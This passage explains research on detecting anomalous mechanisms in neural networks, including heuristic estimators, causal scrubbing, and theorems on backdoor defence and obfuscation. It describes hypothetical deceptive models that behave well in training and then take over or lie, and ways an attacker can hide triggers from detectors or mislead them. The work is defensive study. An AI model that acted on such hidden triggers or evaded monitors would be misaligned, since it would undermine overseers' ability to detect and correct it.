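In the example above, the four reasons give 16 possible sets, all fixed before the new input arrives. Suppose the new input is an ordinary one, where nobody tried to steal the diamond. To leave it unexplained, the defender would have to drop that reason and no longer explain 60% of the trusted cases, which no sensible $\varepsilon$ allows. Now suppose the defender may also use the rule "nobody tried to steal it, except on inputs almost identical to this one". The exception may exclude fewer than one in 10,000 trusted cases, so the set still counts as plausibly good, but it doesn't explain the new input. The defender could write such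 an exception for any input, so every score would be 0 and the detector would flag everything.

Pieces that are too large cause the opposite problem. If the guard and the old footage were a single piece with a share of 0.010, the defender couldn't drop it at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the tampering would pass. If the old footage were in the same piece as the cases where nobody tries to steal the diamond, the tampering would pass at any reasonable $\varepsilon$. The rule needs an explanation with a separate piece for each mechanism, but it doesn't supply that explanation.

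### A model that decides when to misbehave

Being able to drop part of a mechanism matters most when a model has been planning to misbehave all along. Vikrant Varma pointed out in the same ARC discussion that deceptive reasoning might already influence the model's answers on the trusted set. $\pi$ would then include that reasoning, and the later deception could seem to have the usual explanation.

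Christiano's answer relies on the model's decision to be honest, which never changes on the trusted set. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model did there. When the model decides to lie, this sub-explanation doesn't account for the lie, so the score is low.

Filan put a similar case to Xu. A model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and training ends on day 40. The model runs the same date check every day, so it isn't obvious that day 50 involves a new mechanism. Xu replied that an explanation of the model's good behaviour during training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds.

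These examples show that the rule can work even when the same parts of the network are active throughout, but they don't yet show an advantage over statistical detection. If a single activation carried the result of the date check, it would have been constant on the trusted set, and a detector fitted to that activation would react to the smallest change. An explanation-based detector would do better only if the result were spread over many activations that each stayed within their usual range. Both kinds of detector may also flag harmless changes. Xu mentions the case where the year 2024 appears in a model's input for the first time. ARC has a tentative remedy for such false alarms, which relies on a second sensor.

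### An explanation nobody has to read

The detector can use $\pi$ even if nobody understands it. Finding $\pi$ therefore has a different goal from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into something people can understand. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding an explanation people can follow as probably a much harder goal than finding any explanation at all.

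Erik Jenner's version of the proposal makes this especially clear and depends less on heuristic arguments. He imagines a small network that first works out the state of the vault and then predicts the camera image. The diamond may be safe, stolen, or stolen with the theft hidden by a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. Researchers study the network only on trusted inputs, where there is no screen. They learn how the parts involved in those cases fit together and notice other parts that never seem to matter.

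On a normal input, the researchers can calculate the value of each part they understand from the values of the parts that feed into it. When someone puts up a screen, one of the unexplained parts affects the output, and the calculation no longer matches what the network does. They can detect this mismatch without knowing what that part represents.

Jenner then removes the labels even from the parts that are understood. The comparison works just as well, because it uses only which parts matter on trusted inputs and how they are connected. The explanation is then an unlabelled subgraph of the network. A program could search for a subgraph that reproduces the network's behaviour on trusted inputs with the rest scrambled, and then flag new inputs on which the subgraph does much worse.

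This gives the defender something concrete to compute, but its idea of explanation is narrow. A mechanism that uses only the usual parts and connections could go undetected unless the explanation also specifies how those parts normally behave, as with the decision that was always "tell the truth". Jenner also notes that searching the possible subgraphs efficiently is hard. The quality of the trusted inputs also limits the subgraph. If the network has learned to predict what the cameras will show without distinguishing safe diamonds from stolen ones, the subgraph will reproduce that behaviour.

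### Which steps could fail

Kumar also objected that nobody could ever refute the approach. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies, and the proposal seems to define knowledge in a way that rules this out. Christiano disagreed and listed several things that have to work, each of which could fail:

- finding a notion of mechanistic explanation with the right properties
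- judging whether an explanation applies to a particular input
- limiting the sub-explanations enough to avoid constant false alarms
- finding explanations of important behaviours efficiently

He added that ARC's choice of heuristic arguments as the notion of explanation was more specific and could fail even more easily.

The approach also rests on what Christiano called a fuzzier philosophical claim, that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour on the trusted set also applies to the new input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is going on. Christiano thinks people can look for counterexamples even without a precise definition of knowledge. One would be a pair of mechanisms that a model can clearly tell apart but no heuristic argument can. Another would be a case where ordinary training produces a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper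 with the sensors, and no heuristic argument separates this from the normal behaviour. If the other steps succeed, researchers can also test whether the detector catches backdoors.

ARC regards finding the explanations as the main technical risk. It had some intuition for why it should be possible to define an explanation and check it against a particular case, but no comparably simple reason to expect that anyone can find explanations for large models.

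An efficient test may not always be able to distinguish two mechanisms, even when they are clearly different. ARC's closest example of a failure is Fermat's primality test, a quick calculation that every prime passes. A few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass it through a series of coincidences. Better tests can distinguish these numbers from primes, but mathematicians had Fermat's test for many years before they found one. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim that an efficient test always exists is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

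Xu was similarly cautious in 2023, when he told Filan that the research would most likely produce nothing, but that if it worked at all it would probably solve a lot. In 2026 an ARC researcher, giving a personal view of the agenda, listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that ARC had mostly set aside for the time being. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but nobody had yet turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. ARC was concentrating on the earlier problem of explaining why models perform well.

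## Heuristic arguments as a definition of explanation

A program can apply the detection rule only if someone defines what counts as an explanation $\pi$. Xu told Filan informally that a mechanism is something close to an argument that makes it obvious why a system behaves well in training. Mathematical proof is the natural candidate for a formal definition, since computers can already check proofs.

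Researchers have proved some facts about small networks, such as lower bounds on their accuracy at simple algorithmic tasks. A short proof may not exist for a large network, or nobody may be able to find one. A proof has to rule out every way the conclusion could fail, including coincidences that nobody has noticed.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses a game of billiards to show how demanding proof is. Fifteen balls start at random positions in the left half of a frictionless table, all moving at the same speed in random directions. If the balls move independently, each is almost equally likely to be in either half 20 seconds later, so the chance that most of them are in the left half is about 50%. A proof would also have to account for unlikely starts, such as every ball travelling straight up and down and never leaving the left half. For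 a large and complicated enough system, it would have to show that something like life is unlikely to evolve there and rearrange things.

Proof is also too lenient in one respect. Suppose a function takes 20 bits and always returns 1. Someone can prove this by trying all 1,048,576 inputs, but the proof doesn't show why they all gave the same result. The 2022 paper would count it as an explanation, but a bad one. A good explanation makes the behaviour much less surprising without containing as many surprises of its own. As a crude measure, the paper suggests the logarithm of the behaviour's probability given the explanation, minus the explanation's length.

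### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. To estimate how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime, they can treat the two as independent and multiply the probabilities, getting about one in a hundred. Such estimates can change with new information. The same reasoning gives about one in a hundred for $x$ and $x+1$, but the estimate falls to zero once someone points out that one of the two must be even.

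Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence and want to build a program around it. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity $Y$ and one or more arguments $\pi$, and returns a best estimate, $G(Y \mid \pi)$. A proof checker stays silent until it receives a complete proof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number, even without any arguments. Unless an argument relates two quantities, it multiplies their estimates:

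$$G(XY \mid \pi) = G(X \mid \pi)\,G(Y \mid \pi)$$

Suppose two activations $X_1$ and $X_2$ both have mean 0. Without further information, the estimate for their product is $0 \times 0 = 0$. Now an argument traces both activations back through the weights and finds that $X_1 = z_1$ and $X_2 = 0.5z_1 + 0.87z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the activations share $z_1$, they have a covariance of 0.5. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the estimate changes to

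$$\mu_1\mu_2 + \sigma_{12} = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$$

The default can also be badly wrong when parts of a network share inputs. In one small Boolean circuit from the 2022 paper, treating all the gates as independent gives a probability of about 0.47 that the output is 1, but the true probability is 0.25 because two of the gates share an input.

The authors also want the estimator to have other properties. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. If there is a proof that a quantity can't be negative, the estimate shouldn't be negative once the estimator is given that proof. Irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all these properties.

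### Carrying a distribution through the weights

Neural networks also apply nonlinear functions, most commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. One example is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that uses only means gives 0 for the sum and then $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$ for the output. This estimate must be too low, since the output is never negative and is often positive.

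Keeping track of the variance as well fixes this. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The mean of a ReLU applied to such a variable is its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$ (here $\pi$ is the number, not an explanation):

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.564$$

This calculation doesn't require running the function on any input. It also shows what the answer depends on. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a covariance of 0.5, the variance of the sum would be 3 and the mean output would be about 0.69. If $x_2$ were always equal to $-x_1$, the output would always be 0.

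Covariance propagation does this for a whole network, one layer at a time. If the activations entering a layer have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, multiplying them by the weight matrix $W$ gives sums with mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. The outputs of the ReLUs are no longer Gaussian, so the method replaces their distribution with a Gaussian that has roughly the same mean and covariance, then continues to the next layer.

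This replacement introduces errors. In the example, the ReLU's output has mean 0.564 and variance 0.682, and it is exactly 0 half the time. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative about a quarter of the time. If a second ReLU follows, covariance propagation therefore estimates a mean of about 0.69. The true mean is still 0.564, because a second ReLU doesn't change numbers that are already non-negative.

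Some relationships don't appear in the covariances. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$, and $Z = XY$. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is 0, and the mean of $XYZ$ is 0 under a Gaussian model, even though $XYZ$ is always 1. The third cumulant measures the part of a three-way relationship that means and covariances don't account for. Higher cumulants measure the part of a relationship among more variables that lower cumulants don't account for.

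Cumulant propagation carries these quantities through the network too, and treats any it doesn't track as 0. A thousand activations form about 166 million groups of three, so tracking everything soon becomes impractical. An argument $\pi$ can then be a list of the relationships worth tracking.

The weakness of this method is that it can contradict itself. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and the method tracks a covariance of 0.9 between $X$ and $Y$ and another of 0.9 between $Y$ and $Z$. If it doesn't track the covariance between $X$ and $Z$, it estimates

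$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2$$

A square can't have a negative mean. The obvious repair here is to guess $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the missing covariance, which gives 0.42. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues don't know of a repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation. They regard cumulant propagation as an illustration rather than the estimator they are looking for.

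### Two ways to get a Gaussian

A statistical detector and covariance propagation can both describe the same activations with a Gaussian. The detector fits its Gaussian to activations recorded on trusted inputs, while covariance propagation derives one from the weights and a description of the inputs.

The fitted Gaussian will often be more accurate. With 10,000 samples of the double ReLU, the average would typically be within about 0.01 of the true mean, while the deduced value is off by more than 0.12. The case for deduction is that its estimate includes only the regularities the argument has derived, whereas a sampled average includes the effect of every regularity in the network, whether or not anyone can explain it. The error of 0.12 is a sign that the argument left out a regularity, in this case that the first ReLU never produces a negative number.

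Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a starker example. A function takes $n$ bits, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0 but reveals nothing else about its structure. Someone then runs the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is now 1, on the assumption that the hundred inputs are representative. A deductive estimate is only

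$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

which for 20 bits is about 0.0001. The hundred results count as a hundred terms of the average, but nothing in the argument connects them to the inputs that nobody tried. If the function really does always return 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of this, and the estimator can return 1 once it has that explanation.

The deductive answer is more attractive when an attacker may have chosen how the model behaves on the samples, though it looks perverse to anyone who only wants to know the average. Suppose an attacker builds a backdoored model that behaves perfectly on every trusted input. More trusted samples increase confidence in a sampling estimate but reveal nothing about the trigger. Under the deductive estimator, those samples are almost no evidence of good behaviour on other inputs, so an argument has to derive that behaviour from the weights.

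Part of the weights checks for the trigger. The argument can include the claim that this check never succeeds on the trusted distribution, but only as an explicit step, which is false when the trigger appears. The step is still false if an attacker only makes the samples look typical.

That advantage disappears if the defender uses the deduced Gaussian the same way as a fitted one. A detector that flags unlikely activations has an accepted region whether the defender deduced or fitted its Gaussian, and an attacker can try to put the trigger's activations inside that region. The defender also needs a description of the inputs to deduce the Gaussian. The examples above assume one, but nobody has a formula for photographs or English sentences, so at least the description would probably have to come from data.

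An attacker can also make deduction harder. Scrambling a circuit without changing its outputs doesn't affect a sampling estimate, but an efficient proof about the circuit would require unscrambling it. The 2022 paper takes this as evidence that proofs reveal structure in a way that sampling doesn't, but scrambling is therefore a greater threat to a defender who relies on deduction than to one who relies on sampling.

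Alignment Research Center staff call deductive estimates "mechanistic" but acknowledge that they have no formal definition of the word. Their rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. The rule includes pseudorandom sampling because a fixed list of random-looking inputs gives the same kind of evidence as a random sample.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a rival definition, causal scrubbing, that doesn't require deduction. A researcher states a hypothesis about which features of the input matter to each part of a network. The hypothesis implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given part. The researcher swaps that part's activations between such inputs and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The more that remains, the better the hypothesis explains the behaviour.

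For the two activations with a covariance of 0.5, a hypothesis that treats $X_1$ and $X_2$ as unrelated lets the researcher take $X_1$ from one input and $X_2$ from another. The average of their product then falls from 0.5 to 0, so the hypothesis fails. A better hypothesis allows swaps only between inputs with the same $z_1$, which keeps the average at 0.5.

Researchers can apply this test to real networks without inventing a heuristic estimator. But the 0.5 comes from running the network, so the evidence is inductive. If a trigger check gives the same result on every trusted input, swapping its activations between those inputs changes nothing, and a hypothesis that ignores the check can get a perfect score. A defender could still notice if the check's result changes on a new input, but the test gives no reason to include the check in the explanation. Jenner's search for a subgraph that works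 when the rest of the network is scrambled has the same limitation.

### Errors the estimator should not be able to predict

ARC's list of desired properties didn't narrow the choice of estimator enough, so *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. This matters for anomaly detection because the detector treats a gap between the estimate and the model's actual result as evidence of a new mechanism. If the estimator makes poor use of $\pi$, a gap may appear even though $\pi$ covers the mechanism.

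Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before anyone calculates a digit, 4.5 is a reasonable estimate for each, so the estimate of the sum is 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and an argument that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

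The first property they propose is iterated estimation. Let $\Pi$ be a set of arguments and $\Pi'$ a smaller set taken from it. Then

$$G(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

With no arguments, the estimate of the sum is 90, and the expected value of the estimate once the first digit is known is also 90. If the first digit were expected to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

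Error orthogonality extends this to clues from other quantities. If $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are both taken from $\Pi$, then

$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \,\big|\, \Pi_2\big) = 0$$

The first factor is the error in the estimate of $Y$, and the second is an estimate of another quantity $X$ that uses no more information than the estimate of $Y$. If the estimator predicted a positive correlation between the two, it could improve its estimate of $Y$ by adding a multiple of its estimate of $X$.

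Both properties require the estimator to estimate its own output, which makes them hard to use as a guide. For example, an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule that detects such questions and returns the required answer. This motivated an objective version, called accuracy, which requires the estimator's errors to average to zero over a chosen distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain other estimates.

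This version ran into trouble on simple problems, such as estimating the mean product of several normal variables with mean 0. The exact answer is found by listing every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiplying the covariances of the pairs in each, and adding up the results. Four variables have three such pairings, but 20 have more than 654 million. Suppose one argument adds up some of the pairings and another adds up others. Combining the two partial sums into an accurate estimate with a weighted sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. The paper also gives an approximate method, but it can take exponentially long when two arguments cover nearly the same pairings.

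The second problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is calculated by choosing one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for every such choice. There were three reasonable estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole matrix. Combining them by linear regression is accurate over random matrices. But for a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is negative, although the permanent is 0 and no matrix without negative entries can have a negative permanent. A more natural method multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate from the overall total. This avoids negative answers for matrices without negative entries but fails the accuracy test.

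The choice of distribution was also arbitrary. The 2024 paper concludes that accuracy is a poor substitute for the original properties. The authors had no alternative they found satisfactory, but they still thought a suitable property might exist.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

Unlike a correct proof, which never moves its reader further from the truth whatever its source, a valid heuristic argument can do so. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum of terms that are each $+1$ or $-1$. With no evidence favouring either value, the estimate starts at 0. Suppose there are 100 terms, half of each kind, so the true sum is 0. Someone who reveals only the positive terms moves the estimate to 50 without saying anything false.

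Letting a second person argue the other side doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 33 terms are worth 2 and 66 are worth $-1$, so the true sum is again 0. If two debaters take turns revealing one term each, then after 33 turns each the estimate is $66 - 33 = 33$, because the debater arguing for a high value moves the estimate twice as far with each term. Here the other debater can eventually reveal the remaining terms, but for some infinite sums the estimate never settles on the true value.

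An explanation-based detector could fail in the same way. In an earlier example, a safety score was 0.25 above its average, and the usual mechanisms accounted for 0.04 of this. Suppose that 0.04 is the sum of contributions of $+0.30$ and $-0.26$. If an explanation includes only the $+0.30$, it appears to account for the whole deviation, and the detector misses the anomaly. Including only the $-0.26$ could cause a false alarm. The detection rule selects the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least, so it might select such a one-sided explanation unless the requirement to explain the trusted set rules it out.

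A defender who rejects explanations from untrusted sources still has to search for one. The 2024 paper suggests that gradient descent might find the arguments while it trains the model. A search that rewards arguments for making the model's good performance look likely may favour misleading ones, even without an attacker. Someone who controls the training could try to exploit this.

Xu and his co-authors don't claim to have a defence against misleading arguments. In 2022 they wrote that a robust estimate would have to account for how someone selected the arguments, which an estimator can't do if it is given only the arguments. They hoped that the worst failures were limited to badly behaved quantities. For well-behaved ones, they wanted an argument good enough that no set of misleading additions could move the estimate far.

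In 2024 Christiano and colleagues discussed surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for each computation it contains, so a long list of selected terms would count as a poor explanation. The penalty would help a defender search for good arguments, but Christiano and colleagues say it wouldn't stop a selected argument from fooling the estimator.

An explanation might also just contain the average it is supposed to explain. To address this, ARC proposed in 2025 to test the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network. This test is part of its "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

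### From an average to one input

An explanation of average behaviour is only useful to a detector if it leads to a verdict on a particular input. The 2024 paper gives a formal version of Neyman's test, using the model's loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model did. The defender finds arguments $\Pi$ that explain why the model $M$ does well on the trusted distribution, so that

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x, M(x))] \,\big|\, \Pi\big)$$

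is low. When the model also gets a low loss on a new input $x^*$, the defender calculates

$$G\big(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \,\big|\, \Pi\big)$$

and flags the input if this estimate is high. In the paper's example, a financial assistant normally gets a low loss by making sound decisions, but on one input it gets a low loss by laundering money in a way that the loss doesn't register.

Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for $\Pi$ as a model of the network's activations that is more sophisticated than a Gaussian. This model would be trained to be consistent from one layer to the next and to explain the behaviour in question.

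Even given $\Pi$, the second formula doesn't specify how much information about $x^*$ the estimator may use. In the earlier example, the covariance of 0.5 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ explains why their product averages 0.5. If both activations are 2 on a new input, their product is 4. An estimator that uses neither value gives 0.5, as it would for any other input. One that uses both values gives exactly 4, so no output will ever look unexplained. One that uses only $X_1$ and treats the pair as Gaussian predicts that $X_2$ is 1 and estimates the product as 2, which leaves half of the output unexplained.

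ARC has not specified which of these calculations, if any, is right, so the step from an estimate over a distribution to a verdict on one input is still missing. The detection rule requires the defender to know $r_k(x^*)$, the fraction of an output that is due to reason $k$, but an argument about averages doesn't determine that fraction. A satisfactory method would also have to allow for ordinary novelty. Xu told Filan that the detector shouldn't flag a model that has learned to add when it uses the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever seen.

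## What any detector can achieve against an attacker who knows it

The arguments so far concern particular detectors and might not apply to a better one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano and colleagues, proves limits on every detector, whether it fits a distribution or looks for an explanation. The paper studies a game between a defender and an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works. A defender with unlimited computing power usually wins, but one with realistic computing power can do almost no better than guess against some attackers unless the defender has further information.

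### The rules of the game

In the game, a model is a function that takes an input and returns 0 or 1, such as whether the diamond appears safe. All functions come from a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$, for instance everything that a network of a certain size can compute. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
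3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to decide which it is.

This $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the model's ordinary behaviour the attacker may disturb, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender. It is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in ARC's detection rule. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs from $D$.

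The defender also gets a particular input to judge, because inspecting the model without one can miss backdoors like those in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) hid backdoors in a class of deep networks where even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector find them.

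### Why the attacker can't choose the trigger

An attacker who chose the trigger as well as both functions could make the two cases look the same. Suppose inputs are strings of 20 bits, all equally likely, and each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one string. The attacker picks a random string as the trigger and chooses an $f$ that returns 1 on it. The backdoored function $f^*$ returns 1 on a different random string, so the two functions differ on only two of the 1,048,576 inputs.

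Whether a defender receives $f$ or $f^*$, they see a function with one random special string, together with an unrelated random input, so no detector can do noticeably better than guessing.

The rules prevent this by making the attacker choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn. In the same example, $f$ almost certainly returns 0 at the trigger, so $f^*$ has to return 1 there. The defender wins nearly every game by rejecting any input on which the function returns 1.

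### With unlimited computing power

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the class of functions that return 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 otherwise has a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either value, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For neural networks, ARC says the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

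Theorem 4.1 states that with unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives explicit constants. If the VC dimension is $d$, the best detector's failure rate lies between $\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$ and $15d\varepsilon$, unless the upper figure exceeds one half, in which case the defender can simply guess.

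Suppose the class has dimension $10^6$ and the backdoored function may differ from the original on one input in a billion, so $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$. The product of the dimension and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-3}$, and the failure rate is between about 0.05% and 1.5%. If the functions may differ on one input in a million, the product is 1 and the defender can do practically no better than guessing.

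The lower figure comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes a million inputs on which the class can produce every pattern, gives all but one of them a probability of $\varepsilon$ each, and gives the remaining input the rest. The original function $f$ has random values on the rare inputs, and the backdoored function $f^*$ reverses the value at the trigger. The reversed value is still random, so the defender can't tell the two functions apart. The rare inputs have a total probability of about 0.1%, and the defender loses half the time when one of them comes up. An explanation wouldn't help, since $f^*$ is just as natural a member of the class as $f$.

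### Retraining and voting

The defence that achieves the upper figure has the defender run the model on random inputs and use the results to predict what it should return on the suspicious input, without examining how the model works. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the model's actual output.

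This works because $f$ and $f^*$ rarely differ. If a sample includes no input on which they differ, it contains no trace of the backdoor, so a predictor built from it estimates what the original function would have returned. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is more likely to include an input the attacker altered.

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the proof uses samples of 200 million inputs. At most 20% of these samples include an altered input, and with a dimension of $10^6$, the predictor's average error rate on clean samples is at most 0.5%. A vote over many samples makes the effect of altered inputs negligible, because too few samples contain them to change the result. The vote doesn't remove the errors made on clean samples, because the same input may be hard to predict from every sample. These errors account for nearly all of the 1.5%.

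A detector that wins 98.5% of these games may still not be usable as a monitor. The trigger appears half the time in the game, and the proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of normal inputs. If triggers were rare, those false alarms could far outnumber the real ones.

### Learning and defending in reasonable time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so the next results limit the defender to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The defender can still retrain and vote if the class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples of it.

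Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector can win with any confidence short of certainty, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The required $\varepsilon$ may shrink only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the defender demands more confidence. They use the same method of retraining and voting to prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

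The reverse isn't true, at least if everyone can consult an enormous table of random bits. If each function in a class reads its outputs from a different part of the table, no fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

A variant gives the attacker a possible move by letting each function have one exception, an input with its own stored output. The defender still wins by checking whether the new input is the exception. Reading the function's description works here where learning from examples fails, which is encouraging for explanation-based detection, although the description lists the exception openly. The 2024 paper identifies no natural class that is provably efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. It suggests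 Boolean circuits with few layers as a candidate.

### An exception no fast detector can find

Theorem 5.5 addresses the case where the attacker hides the exception. It covers Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks, and it relies on the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that its outputs stay the same and no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

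Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time detector can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount, even if the two functions differ on only one input out of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of bits in an input. The circuit does contain the information needed to catch the trigger, and a defender with unlimited computing power could extract it and would almost never lose the game. For inputs of 100 bits and a class of dimension $10^6$, Theorem 4.1 implies that such a defender would fail in less than one game in $10^{22}$.

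The attacker uses a pseudorandom function $C_K$, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key $K$. It must also be "puncturable", meaning that the attacker can make a modified key that works everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing useful about the output there. One-way functions are enough to build such a function. The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

| Circuit | Contents before obfuscation | Output at $x^*$ |
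|---|---|---|
| $f$ | Full key | $C_K(x^*)$ |
| $\tilde f$ | Punctured key and a stored output for $x^*$ | $C_K(x^*)$ |
| $f^*$ | Punctured key and the opposite stored output | $1 - C_K(x^*)$ |

The original $f$ with a random input looks the same as $f$ with $x^*$, because $x^*$ is random and the attacker chose $f$ without knowing it. Next, $f$ and $\tilde f$ return the same output on every input, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. Finally, $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ only in the stored bit. A detector could tell them apart only by recognising the correct bit without the full key, which the pseudorandom function prevents. Any efficient detector that distinguished the first case from the last would have to tell apart the pair in at least one of these steps.

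An explanation-based detector is meant to catch the kind of difference that separates $f^*$ from $f$: $f^*$ returns a stored exception on the trigger but calculates its output from the key on other inputs. An accurate explanation of $f^*$ would include this, but no efficient algorithm can find the explanation from the weights and use it to judge the input, because that algorithm would be a successful detector. Using heuristic arguments, attributions or causal scrubbing doesn't change this if the defender has to compute everything from the circuit and its behaviour on samples.

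The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but it doesn't show that real models resemble them. Bogdanov and colleagues say that neural-network backdoors relying on this kind of obfuscation are far from practical. The attacker in the proof also obfuscates the original function, which only produces random-looking bits. A defender who starts with an ordinary model is better off, though the theorem doesn't show by how much.

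### What the defender might know about training

The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who has information beyond the finished circuit. In the proof, a defender with the full key $K$ could compute $C_K$ on the new input and compare it with the circuit's output. The two differ only at the trigger, so the defender would win every time.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of how a model was produced might serve the same purpose. A developer who trains a model has the training data and can observe the whole process, while the defender in the game sees only the result. ARC proposes a version of the game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations. This is also a reason to build an explanation during training instead of searching for one afterwards.

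This is a reasonable response to the theorem, but it isn't yet a defence. The key in the proof is a short string with an obvious use, and the analogy doesn't specify which part of an ordinary training run corresponds to it. The record may also have to be very complete. Goldwasser and colleagues consider letting a customer demand proof that a company ran the agreed training algorithm, but one of their backdoors changes only the algorithm's random numbers, so the proof would have to cover those too.

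### Attackers who only supply training data

The attacker in the game can choose any function in the class, which amounts to writing the model's weights directly. Many real attackers, though, can only add examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker can't use the kind of secret that defeats the defender in Theorem 5.5.

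Kaneko considers an attacker with a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, where the rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way.

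In one experiment, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 examples of triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

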